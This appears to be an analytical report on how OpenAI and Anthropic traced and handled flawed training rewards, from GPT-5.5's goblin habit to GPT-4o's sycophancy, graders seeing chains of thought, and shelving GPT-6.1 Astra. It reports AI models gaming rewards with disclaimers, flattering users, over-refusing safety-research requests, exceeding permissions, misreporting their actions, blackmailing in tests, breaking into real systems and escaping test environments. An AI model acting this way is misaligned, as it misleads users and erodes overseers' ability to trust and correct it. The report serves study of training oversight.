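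Defects that make tests less reliable are a particular problem because the decision to defer depends on those tests. If a reward has influenced how a model writes its chain of thought, a developer who judges the defect to be minor is relying partly on evidence that the defect may have distorted.

Redwood Research argues that errors like the one Anthropic tolerated in Mythos Preview could be fatal in future, riskier deployments, and that they will become more likely as developers hand more of AI development to AI systems. This is one reason to disagree with Anthropic's decision. The argument is more about the processes that let the error through than the damage it did to one model. Even if Anthropic is right that Mythos Preview itself posed little additional risk, the argument implies that a harmless outcome is not enough reason to leave those processes unchanged.

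Later events weaken the case for relying on tests before release. In 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's assessment of these incidents states that its auditing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company suspects that flawed training environments contributed but has not established how much.

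A developer can check whether a model is mentioning goblins less often by counting the word in a sample of its answers, and the count stays valid whatever the flawed reward taught the model. For a defect in the chain of thought, the developer needs evidence that does not rely on the model's written reasoning, such as how the model acts when nothing indicates that it is being tested. Without such evidence, the developer cannot know whether the defect is small enough to leave uncorrected until the next model.

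## The OpenAI goblin case

Mentions of goblins are easy to count, and OpenAI began its investigation by counting them. Its account, published on 29 April 2026, runs from GPT-5.1, launched in November 2025, to GPT-5.5, launched a few days before publication.

### From a verbal tic to a personality

After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for specific verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

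"Goblin" was therefore 2.75 times as common as before, and "gremlin" about one and a half times. OpenAI doesn't give the actual rates, so the 175% rise for "goblin" could be from 4 mentions in 100,000 answers to 11, or from 4 in 100 to 11. The rate was probably low, since OpenAI says the prevalence "did not look especially alarming" at the time. OpenAI also says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

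With GPT-5.4, OpenAI and its users noticed a larger increase in goblin mentions, and this time staff looked at where the mentions occurred. Many were in responses to users who had selected "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality whose system prompt told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so a response with Nerdy had, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as a response without it. The other third of the mentions were in responses to users who had not chosen Nerdy.

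OpenAI reasoned that a trend picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly. But the uneven spread does not by itself suggest that a reward was the cause, because a model told to be playful will probably mention more goblins however it was trained. OpenAI accepts that the prompt explains part of the habit. OpenAI suspected training because goblins seemed to become more common with each release.

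### What the audit compared

OpenAI used Codex to examine outputs that its models had generated during RL. Within each task, it compared the rewards for outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards for outputs that contained neither. Comparing within a task matters because goblins fit some tasks better than others. If fantasy stories earned high scores, a comparison across all tasks would link goblins with high scores even if no grader scored outputs higher for mentioning them.

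The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. It scored outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

OpenAI's 76.2% is the share of datasets in which goblin answers scored higher, not how much higher they scored. A dataset in which they scored 0.2 higher on average and one in which they scored 0.002 higher would count equally. OpenAI calls the rewards for creature metaphors "particularly high" but doesn't publish the size of the difference, which determines how hard training pushes the model towards goblins.

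OpenAI doesn't publish the number of datasets either. If mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward, about half of the datasets would still favour creatures by chance. The smallest number of datasets that can give 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring creatures. A fair coin tossed 21 times lands heads 16 or more times only about 1.3% of the time. If the datasets were independent, luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, and a larger audit would make it less likely still. But OpenAI was looking through its rewards for one that stood out, and the more rewards it checked, the more likely one was to stand out by luck.

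It is also unclear whether the grader gave higher scores for the word "goblin" or for the style around it. Answers that mention goblins are probably more whimsical throughout, and OpenAI built this reward to favour playful answers. Someone with access to the grader could test this by replacing "goblin" with a plain word and rescoring the otherwise unchanged answer, but OpenAI doesn't report doing so.

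The distinction would matter to a developer who wanted to repair the reward. If the grader favoured whimsy in general, training it to ignore goblins would leave it favouring other whimsical words. OpenAI avoided the problem by removing the reward.

### How far the habit had spread

OpenAI still had to explain why goblins also appeared without the Nerdy prompt. It tracked creature words through training, both with and without the prompt, and found the nearly equal rise mentioned earlier.

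OpenAI concludes that the habit probably transferred from the Nerdy training to everything else. Transfer would produce this pattern, but so would anything else in training that raised both rates, such as another reward that also favored goblins. To tell these apart, OpenAI could have repeated part of the training without the Nerdy reward and checked whether mentions of goblins still increased under other prompts. It reports no such run and says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer.

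GPT-5.5 is better evidence that the habit no longer depended on the prompt. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with this model, yet mentions of goblins and gremlins were more common in its traffic than in GPT-5.4's, excluding Nerdy responses.

People outside OpenAI noticed as well. Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’* reports that LMArena, a leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models, confirmed that GPT-5.5 used words such as "gremlin" and "troll" more often. Mint gives no numbers, but the observation is still useful because GPT-5.5 ran on LMArena without an instruction against mentioning creatures, and because it doesn't depend on OpenAI's measurements. Mint also mentions complaints from users of OpenClaw, a platform on which an AI model operates the user's computer. Those are harder to interpret because OpenClaw users choose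 a persona for the model, and some personas may encourage it to mention goblins.

GPT-5.5's SFT data contained many examples with the words "goblin" and "gremlin". This is consistent with the feedback loop described earlier, but it doesn't show how much the loop contributed. OpenAI doesn't say what share of the data contained these words, and a word search can't identify whether an earlier model or a person wrote a given example. Further investigation showed that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

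OpenAI shows that the Nerdy reward favoured creatures but doesn't explain why a reward for nerdiness would favour goblins over, say, robots. The habit may predate GPT-5.1. If so, the reward may have amplified an existing slight tendency to mention goblins, and removing the reward would stop the amplification but leave the original cause in place.

### Four remedies

OpenAI reports four remedies, and as it describes them, none changed the weights of a model that had already learned the habit.

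| Remedy | What it changed | Which models it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy personality | How people used ChatGPT | Models already released, such as GPT-5.4 |
| Removing the reward | Later training | Models with RL still to come |
| Filtering creature words from training data | Later training | Models trained on the filtered data |
| Adding an instruction to Codex | How GPT-5.5 runs in Codex | GPT-5.5, in Codex only |

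OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. GPT-5.4 itself stayed the same, but users could no longer select the prompt that brought out most of the goblins. OpenAI attributes a drop in GPT-5.4 Thinking's use of creature words to this change. Based on the earlier percentages, ChatGPT's total goblin mentions would fall by about 66% if former Nerdy users went on to see goblins only as often as everyone else. The remaining third would need a different remedy.

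The root-cause correction has two parts, removing the reward and filtering the data. The filter is harder to get right because the creature words also have legitimate uses. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, a troll can be someone who provokes people online, and mathematicians have a pigeonhole principle. A filter that deletes every match would remove good examples along with bad ones. OpenAI says it wanted to stop creatures from appearing too often or in inappropriate contexts, but it doesn't explain how the filter separates those cases from the rest.

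The instruction in Codex came last. OpenAI employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added a line to its system prompt. *GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, a guide for Codex users, dates GPT-5.5's release to 23 April (Vaughan, 2026). On his blog five days later, Willison (2026) quoted the line from the published Codex instructions: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures". The only exception is for creatures unmistakably relevant to the user's query. The six creatures named are the ones OpenAI identified as part of the habit. The frog is missing, although "other animals" would cover it.

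cdr.cz's *Zákaz trollů, goblinů a holubů. Interní pravidla OpenAI zní jako pořádná satira*, an article on a Czech technology site, points out that the ban appears twice in GPT-5.5's instructions and not at all in those for older models in the same file. It also describes a passage in the new instructions that asks the model to be playful and curious. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* quotes a nearby line that tells the model to match the tone of its final answer to its personality. OpenAI was therefore asking for a playful manner and forbidding one of the words that had come with it. Some of the goblins its employees saw in Codex may have been a response to that request, which makes LMArena's observation more valuable as a check.

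For users who like the goblins, OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the ban. The command copies GPT-5.5's instructions, deletes every line that mentions goblins and launches Codex with the rest. It also makes the ban easy to evaluate, since anyone can give the model the same tasks with and without it and count how often the model mentions the creatures. OpenAI says it added the instruction to "mitigate" the habit but gives no before-and-after figures.

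### Why OpenAI patched GPT-5.5

OpenAI's stated reason, the early start of GPT-5.5's training, explains how the model picked up the habit but not why OpenAI then chose a patch over changing the model's weights.

OpenAI doesn't say when it confirmed the cause, so its published account doesn't show whether it could still have removed the reward from GPT-5.5's training. It retired the Nerdy personality more than five weeks before GPT-5.5 came out. If it had finished the audit by then, GPT-5.5 may still have been in RL, and OpenAI could have removed the reward from the remaining steps, and perhaps did. If it finished the audit only in April, after employees had seen the goblins in Codex, the model was probably complete.

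OpenAI doesn't say which stage of training had begun, so outsiders also can't tell how much training it would have had to repeat. If the goblins came mainly from the reward, repeating RL might have been enough, but if they came from the SFT examples, OpenAI would have had to repeat SFT as well. It doesn't estimate what either would have cost.

OpenAI doesn't say whether it gave the finished model a short extra round of training that scored creature words lower, which would have been an obvious thing to try. This is the most important omission for other developers. If OpenAI did try this and the model kept mentioning goblins, that would be rare evidence from a commercial model of how persistent a rewarded habit can be. If it never tried because one line of text was good enough, other developers can't learn from this case whether retraining works.

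Patching was probably sensible for a habit this harmless. But nobody outside OpenAI can say that it was the only practical choice, and OpenAI doesn't claim it was.

### Goblins in GPT-5.6 and GPT-6

If the root-cause correction worked, later models should mention fewer goblins without being told not to. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) is dated 26 June, 58 days after the goblin account, and the first GPT-6 models followed in September. As of late 2026, no published goblin rate that would test the correction has come to light for GPT-5.6 or any GPT-6 model.

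OpenAI's published information about the newer models' writing is suggestive at best. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for the flagship model, reports how often Astra makes false claims about its abilities and how often it tries to get around restrictions, but gives no measure of verbal habits. Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) covers two cheaper models and reports that their answers in technical conversations contain fewer "unusual turns of phrase". That description would include mentions of goblins in explanations of software bugs, but also many unrelated expressions.

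OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, warns that Astra "may use recurring phrases across sessions". It offers a prompt to prevent stock phrases such as "delve" and "Bottom Line:". The prompt doesn't mention any creatures. If developers were still complaining about goblins, OpenAI would have had a reason to include them, so their absence is mild evidence that the habit has faded. The prompt also suggests that OpenAI still handles some verbal habits with instructions.

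It is unclear whether the ban is still in Codex. *Integrate with Codex*, a guide by the Chinese company DeepSeek to running its models in OpenAI's tool, reproduces a long set of Codex instructions that doesn't mention goblins. The instructions do ban a different habit, praising a plan by contrasting it with an obviously worse one. But DeepSeek doesn't say which OpenAI model the instructions were written for, and it may have edited them. It would also have had no reason to keep a remedy for GPT-5.5's goblins in instructions for its own model.

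Even if OpenAI had dropped the ban for newer models, that would be only indirect evidence. A direct test would give GPT-5.5 and a later model the same few thousand prompts, with no instruction about creatures, and count the creature words in the answers. Some prompts should ask for playful writing, because the habit was strongest there. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the flagship, writes more concisely by default. The count should therefore be per thousand words, since shorter answers would tend to contain fewer creature words even if the habit were unchanged.

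OpenAI filtered its data for the creature words it knew about, so a tester would also need to check for others. A model trained on that data could stop mentioning goblins but still mention imps or badgers out of place, and a tester who counted only the original words would wrongly conclude that the problem was fixed. Checking for every kind of out-of-place creature requires someone to judge each use.

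A low count would not show which change caused it. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 differ from GPT-5.5 in many ways besides the deleted reward and filtered examples, and OpenAI may have discouraged flowery language in general. To attribute the low count to the correction, OpenAI would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the old reward and data and one without. Doing this with a flagship model would be very expensive, though it is feasible with a small one.

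### What one developer's account can establish

The instruction is public, so outsiders have confirmed it, and LMArena's observation supports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 mentions creatures unusually often. Nik Pash, who works on Codex at OpenAI, replied to a post about the matter, "This is indeed one of the reasons." Mint reports that his reply seemed to confirm the problem, though his wording allows for other reasons behind the ban.

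The diagnosis depends on OpenAI's own account. Only OpenAI has the reward scores, training curves and SFT data, and it has released none of them in a form that others could reanalyse. Press coverage doesn't add independent evidence. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, for example, repeats OpenAI's percentages. Hindsight may have shaped the account, though there is little reason to think that OpenAI invented a flaw in its own training. OpenAI wrote the account after settling on a cause and presents it as a series of clues leading to that cause. It doesn't mention any other rewards that looked suspicious, or explanations that it considered and dropped.

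OpenAI also chose which case to publish. The goblins were funny and harmless, and OpenAI found a cause. A developer has less incentive to describe a habit that embarrassed it or that it couldn't explain. A single case selected this way can't show how common flawed rewards are or how often developers trace them, though the goblins may point to a deeper problem in AI training, as The Decoder's headline claims.

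The case gives an idea of how long tracing can take under favourable conditions. The habit involved a distinctive word that anyone could search for, and most of its occurrences came from one small group of users. Even so, about four months passed between November, when OpenAI first counted mentions of goblins, and March, when it retired the Nerdy personality.

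## How developers handled other affected models

OpenAI patched GPT-5.5 without changing its weights. A year earlier, when an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter its users, it withdrew the update within days. OpenAI and Anthropic have since dealt with defective models in several other ways, including undoing part of a training run and shelving a model before release.

Not all of these models had a flawed reward. In some cases the developer found a fault in the scoring, while in others it saw bad behaviour and acted without establishing the cause. Cases of the second kind show how developers respond to a defective model, but not whether correcting a reward would have helped.

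| Model | When the developer found the defect | First response | Later correction | Did it show that a reward was flawed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Within days of release | Edited the system prompt, then restored the earlier version | New tests and changes to training | Probable, but OpenAI published no test |
| Claude Mythos Preview, February 2026 | During RL | Went back three days | Changed the environments | Yes, by Anthropic's account |
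| Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | After the error had affected all three | Kept the models and disclosed the error | Rebuilt its RL environments | Yes (wrong input), with unknown effect |
| GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking | In a later scan of past runs | Kept the models and disclosed the error | Automatic detection of such errors | Yes (wrong input), with no large effect found |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | By the time of their system card | Updated system prompts | Training changes planned for later models | A regression alone can't show it |
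| OpenAI models in training, August 2026 | After an attack by its agents in July | Paused RL | Stricter isolation, monitoring and grading | No |
| Anthropic models in training, August 2026 | After models broke into real systems | Paused higher-risk environments | A new monitor and manual reviews | Suspected as one cause |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | In tests before release | Shelved the model | Reportedly, more RL from the same base model | No |

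### Withdrawing the GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day, according to its account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday it was clear that the model was too eager to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

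The prompt edit was a runtime patch that OpenAI needed for only a day or two. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025), a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, calls it a temporary fix. OpenAI says it made the edit to relieve much of the harm quickly but doesn't report how much the flattery decreased. It could then withdraw the update easily by restoring the version of GPT-4o that people had been using the week before, though this did not correct the withdrawn weights.

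OpenAI's RL combines separately weighted scores for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The update also included changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

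Two changes can together make training favor flattery even if neither would do so alone. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.20 below a plain one. If a thumbs-up score gives the flattering answer an extra 0.12, it is still 0.08 behind. If some other change instead halves the main reward's influence, the flattering answer is 0.10 behind. With both changes, the flattering answer loses 0.10 from the main reward and gains 0.12 from the thumbs-up score, which puts it 0.02 ahead.

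OpenAI says it often tests small adjustments separately before combining them, and a fault like this one appears only when they are combined. It did test the combined model before launch, but none of its required pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Its general behaviour tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

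The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the measures it uses in such trials, so a flattering model could score well in the trial for the same reason it did in training. The expert testers' unease did not come from user feedback and was a better warning.

A flawed reward is the most likely explanation here, but OpenAI published its account a week after the release and worded it cautiously. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the thumbs-up score, which would have shown how much that score mattered. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

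It is unclear what OpenAI did to the reward afterwards. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to refine its training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. Its fuller account adds tests for sycophancy before each release, an optional trial phase for volunteers and a commitment to block launches over behavioural problems. Most of these measures would catch the next sycophantic model before release, but they don't show whether OpenAI removed the thumbs-up score or gave it less weight. OpenAI also doesn't say how sycophantic the restored version was, only that its answers were "more balanced" than those of the model it had just withdrawn.

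### Undoing three days of training

In February 2026, Anthropic caught one of its flawed rewards during the training of Claude Mythos Preview and undid three days of RL. Those three days had taught the model two odd habits, which Anthropic described that August. The model wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to raise its score on a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers.

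The disclaimers are a plain case of reward hacking, since an answer can include many caveats without being more honest. The notes resemble the goblins, since some training prompts mentioned a reviewer and Anthropic thinks the model carried the habit over from those tasks to the rest. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model learned the behaviour and changed the environments so that the model would not learn it again.

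Watching the model during RL made this possible. Anthropic began building tools for that after noticing, only late in training, that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, tended to cheat on tasks. By 2026 the tools included an automated review of every environment before and during a run.

This is the most complete root-cause correction among the public cases, because Anthropic changed both the source of the behaviour and the weights it had shaped. But Anthropic gives no count of the notes or disclaimers before and after the correction, so outsiders can't check how well it worked. The correction also left other faults in place. Anthropic says in its April risk update that the model still showed some reward hacking of a kind seen in earlier runs, and that the company had reduced the direct effects without eliminating them.

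Anthropic corrected another set of behaviours in Mythos Preview without returning to an earlier point in training. When its staff began using an early version of the model, it sometimes gave itself more access than it was supposed to have, cleaned up destructively, or did more than it was asked to. Anthropic added RL environments designed to provoke these actions and penalise them. In some variants, the task starts with a record in which the model has already misbehaved, and training teaches it to admit what went wrong and avoid making things worse.

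The new environments gave no reward for finishing the task. If they had, the model could have scored well by doing what was forbidden where the grader wouldn't notice. Anthropic also made the new tasks different from both its tests and the office settings where the problem had appeared, so that any improvement in those settings would have to come from the model generalising what it had learned.

The main cause in this case may have been a gap in training rather than a flawed reward. Anthropic believes that its earlier training had not covered such situations, although errors in its environments may have contributed. If the gap was the main cause, the remedy was to add training that covered those situations.

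### Keeping models whose graders saw their reasoning

Anthropic did not redo any training to correct the error that exposed chains of thought to graders. The error affected about 8% of RL episodes for Mythos Preview, in tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems.

That 8% counts the episodes in which the reward code had access to the model's reasoning, though some of that code may not have used it. For example, a program that compares a final number with an answer key doesn't need the reasoning. But Anthropic says that in some cases the code included preference models, a kind of reward model, which could well give a higher score to reasoning that sounds careful and harmless.

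Anthropic reported the error on 7 April 2026. In its August account, the company said it had traced the error to several misconfigurations in the software behind its environments. It said the discovery came before that month's freeze but gave no date. During the freeze, Anthropic introduced a common specification for rewards and environments, with technical safeguards against exposing the reasoning again. These changes protect later runs, but Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 kept any effects of training with graders that could see their reasoning.

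Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. In one test, Anthropic replaced the model's written reasoning with a paraphrase. The model solved mathematics problems as well as before, so it was probably not hiding useful information in its choice of words. Another test, SHADE-Arena, measures whether a model can complete a secret side task without being detected. On attempts with long chains of thought, earlier models succeeded undetected about 0% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so about 3.8% of the time.

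The evidence does not show that the error caused that rise. Mythos Preview is more capable than its predecessors in general, and its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.6, had the same error. To isolate the error's effect, Anthropic would need to compare Mythos Preview with an otherwise identical model trained without the error, and it reports no such model.

Even repeating RL without the flawed reward might not remove every influence on Mythos Preview's reasoning. Early in its training, the model learned from transcripts of previous Claude models, which had learned from older ones. Anthropic says some of those earlier models had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

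Anthropic kept the model partly because it had not relied heavily on the model's reasoning as evidence. The April report warns that models often leave out unflattering information, and that reading a model's reasoning is not generally a reliable way to tell whether it is attempting something harmful. Anthropic makes the narrower claim that a model can't easily do long, step-by-step thinking that doesn't appear in its text. It judged the overall risk very low, but said the same standard of care would be insufficient for more capable models.

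Redwood Research criticises Anthropic mainly for letting the error recur. A separate, smaller technical fault had already exposed chains of thought to graders in fewer than 0.01% of samples, near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Graders had also seen the reasoning of the older Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to prevent this. Redwood Research argues that the company should have reworked its process after the first technical fault. It thinks a few hours of checking would have revealed the larger one, and that one person could have built a fairly reliable safeguard in a couple of weeks. It describes its account of what happened inside Anthropic as speculative.

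One check it proposes is to read what the graders received in 100 randomly chosen episodes. If 8% of episodes have the error, the sample will contain about eight of them, and the chance that it contains none is roughly 1 in 4,000. The same sample would have had at most about a 1% chance of including the smaller fault. The reader also has to know what to look for, and before the first run on a new set of environments there may be no representative sample to read.

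Redwood Research also credits Anthropic for disclosing the errors. It doesn't consider them typical of Anthropic's safety work, because preserving readable reasoning was not among the company's top priorities. In the same post, Redwood praises OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training.

OpenAI built a system to automatically detect when graders had access to a model's reasoning, ran it over past training runs and found that some graders had read it. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* is an external assessment of a report that OpenAI staff had shared in draft. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of rollouts.

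OpenAI kept the models, but it did more to measure the effect than Anthropic reports having done. It checked whether graders scored differently when they could see the reasoning, and found no difference large enough to measure easily. It also tracked *monitorability*, a score for how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning, and found it fairly constant through the affected part of training. OpenAI reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the monitorability score unaffected, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the model intended for longer reasoning. OpenAI's account of the goblins does not include a comparison with rerun training.

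Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's reassurance. It estimates that the investigation removes about 80% of the extra concern that the error alone would have caused. The investigation makes a large effect unlikely, but it can't rule out a small effect on the scores that added up to something important over a very long run.

If graders saw the reasoning in ten million rollouts, and the reasoning affected the score by one ten-thousandth of the score's ordinary variation, comparing a sample of scores would not reveal the effect. Assuming that small effects add up, as Redwood Research does, those rollouts would together change the reasoning about as much as 1,000 rollouts scored only on their reasoning. Whether the actual effect was large enough to matter therefore depends on how much RL OpenAI did, which the company treats as commercially sensitive.

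In reply, OpenAI points to experiments in which it deliberately trained models with graders that could see the reasoning. All but one of these experiments used more affected samples than any released model had, and the features OpenAI studied did not change substantially. Redwood Research finds this compelling for those features but doubts that every feature changes at the same speed. It worries most that a model might stop mentioning something alarming that it used to mention only rarely, a change the monitorability score might miss.

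In that case, the reasoning might still reveal most harmful actions, and the loss would be an early sign that the model had bad aims. Redwood Research considers this unlikely, and doesn't think these models are capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk directly. It is more concerned that later models may learn from the affected models' output, and that companies will keep making such mistakes when models are more dangerous.

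Neither company replaced a released model with a retrained one. OpenAI has better evidence for that choice because it measured the graders' sensitivity and repeated one of the runs. Anthropic has said only that it doesn't know how large the effect was.

### Patching Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic handled some faults in Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 much as OpenAI had handled GPT-5.5. The models' June 2026 system card reports safety regressions, meaning tests on which the two models did worse than earlier ones. Anthropic dealt with most of these by updating system prompts, and it planned changes to training for future releases.

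A worse test result can have causes other than a flawed reward, as two earlier cases at Anthropic show. When one of its models refused too many requests for help with AI safety research, Anthropic traced the refusals to an imbalance between sets of training data. Prompts with certain stylistic features triggered the refusals, and Anthropic rebalanced the data to fix the problem. Claude models had also resorted to blackmail in some tests. Anthropic believes they learned this behavior in pretraining and that later training did not suppress it enough.

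These cases also help explain why a company might patch first. The remedy for blackmail took several months to develop. Anthropic says that for subtler faults it changes training only once it is confident about the cause, and that it has left some behaviours alone because it hadn't done the work to reach that confidence. These include whistleblowing, where a model reports apparent wrongdoing on its own initiative.

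It also tries to avoid training a model to pass the test that revealed the fault. When monitoring or an audit finds a problem, staff build a small test that recreates it and use that test to compare remedies. The training data for the remedy must come from a different kind of situation, and staff keep the original monitoring out of the process so that it can serve as an independent check afterwards. These precautions are unnecessary when the remedy is only a line in a system prompt.

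### Pausing reinforcement learning

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused RL on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, the company reported on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but its largest planned RL run stayed on hold after that. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August but still held back some smaller experiments, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

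A pause does not change a model's weights, so any effect on the models depends on what OpenAI changed before it resumed. Much of the work was on security, including stronger isolation of the computers that run code written by models. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which uses an estimated 20% or so as much computing as the activity being monitored. For grading, OpenAI said it was improving its reward models to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour across more tasks, and working to reduce behaviour that exploits weak graders.

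OpenAI doesn't say that a flawed reward caused the attack. It also doesn't say whether it returned any model to an earlier checkpoint. It is unclear whether the largest run had already begun, because OpenAI's August post calls it "planned" while the September post says that OpenAI "restarted" it. If the run had begun, the model may have kept what it learned from the old reward models; otherwise, the better ones could have applied from the first step.

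Some evidence suggests that the newer training produced a better model, though the improvement can't be credited to the pause. In tests built from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, while Astra, the later model, never did. OpenAI attributes Astra's behaviour to several changes, including changes in pretraining and "more careful and consistent grading" in RL. Nobody outside the company can separate their effects, and a model that behaves well in tests modelled on one incident may still misbehave in a different setting.

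Anthropic's pause was narrower. After its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations, it stopped using higher-risk RL environments on unreleased models for several weeks. It then added an automatic monitor that checks for attempts to escape a test environment or reach the internet. Reducing a model's reward whenever the monitor catches it can create another flawed reward, because the model may learn to avoid being caught. Anthropic says it modified the version used in training to avoid this incentive, but doesn't explain how. Most RL had resumed by 31 August, though some environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor.

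Anthropic comes closer than OpenAI to naming a flawed reward as a cause. It suspects that environments that rewarded cheating contributed to the incidents. Its experiment with 80 such environments supports this but doesn't establish what caused the real incidents.

The evaluations also had faults. The models were told they had no internet access when they did, and one fictional target shared its name with a real website. A model might have attacked a real system partly because it believed the system was imaginary. Anthropic had not finished investigating whether the models realized the systems were real.

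OpenAI's September pause came after a model gained limited internet access. Before ending the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the weaknesses they found. A Reuters report in The Straits Times (2026) doesn't suggest that a reward was to blame. The reported remedy for this containment failure was better containment, which would limit the damage from a badly trained model but wouldn't improve its training.

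### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests and, in some of them, did not accurately disclose what it had done. The model also tended to exceed its permissions without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

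Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date and singled out how well it kept within the limits of a task. The new version did worse at this. A developer can't assume that a behaviour it has corrected in one model will stay corrected in the next.

OpenAI has not blamed a flawed reward, but one of the model's reported improvements makes that a plausible cause. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Romanian report that draws on Reuters, Jain said the model had improved in some ways, including being less likely to avoid tasks. Jain also spoke of trade-offs in safety work. A reward that discourages giving up could encourage a model to continue when it should have asked for permission, and then to describe the result too favourably. That would explain the improvement and both faults, but it is only a guess, and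 changes to the data could have had the same effect.

OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further RL. If that means the pretrained model, the company can redo post-training without carrying over what the rejected version learned from its rewards. If it means a later checkpoint, that checkpoint may already have some of the faults.

The company gave no new release date when it confirmed the decision. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, might show whether the correction worked, provided it came from the same base model and OpenAI published the same tests for both.

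### Which cases become public

All of these cases come from two companies, and in most of them the company chose what to reveal. This affects any conclusions about how often rewards go wrong and how developers usually respond.

A developer can disclose only the errors it finds. Before OpenAI reported its own lapse, Redwood Research had praised it for protecting its models' reasoning. OpenAI found the lapse because it built a tool to search for it, so a developer without such a tool could make the same error and appear to have a better record. Other companies' silence is therefore not evidence that their rewards were sound, and Anthropic's repeated disclosures do not prove that it makes more mistakes than they do.

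Some responses are also easier to keep private than others. Millions of people were using GPT-4o when it turned sycophantic, and OpenAI had to explain why its behaviour changed twice in a week. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra disrupted a launch planned for the following month. A company that notices a bad reward during training and goes back to a checkpoint has no users to inform. Such rollbacks may be much more common than the single detailed example from Mythos Preview suggests.

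The companies also decide how much evidence to release with their accounts. Anthropic removed passages from the public version of its April report, some because they could help people misuse models and some to protect commercial information. It gave an internal review team access to them and planned to show them to some outside reviewers. OpenAI withheld the scale of its RL, which Redwood Research most needed to judge whether a weak influence on the reasoning could have mattered.

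How reassuring such a report seems depends on what readers assume about the facts it leaves out. Redwood Research finds OpenAI's account very reasonable if the missing facts support the company's conclusions, and somewhat weaker on the published evidence alone. It calls the account "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who suspects that OpenAI chose its evidence to persuade. Redwood doesn't accuse OpenAI of this, but a company has more reason to publish an investigation that found little damage than one that found a great deal, and in both published cases of exposed reasoning, the company kept its models.

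Outside review can narrow these gaps. After Redwood Research commented on the draft, OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions. In a separate pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found several new weaknesses. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. Reuters reported that neither organisation had verified the fixes as of 22 October.

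## Experiments that change training while it is running

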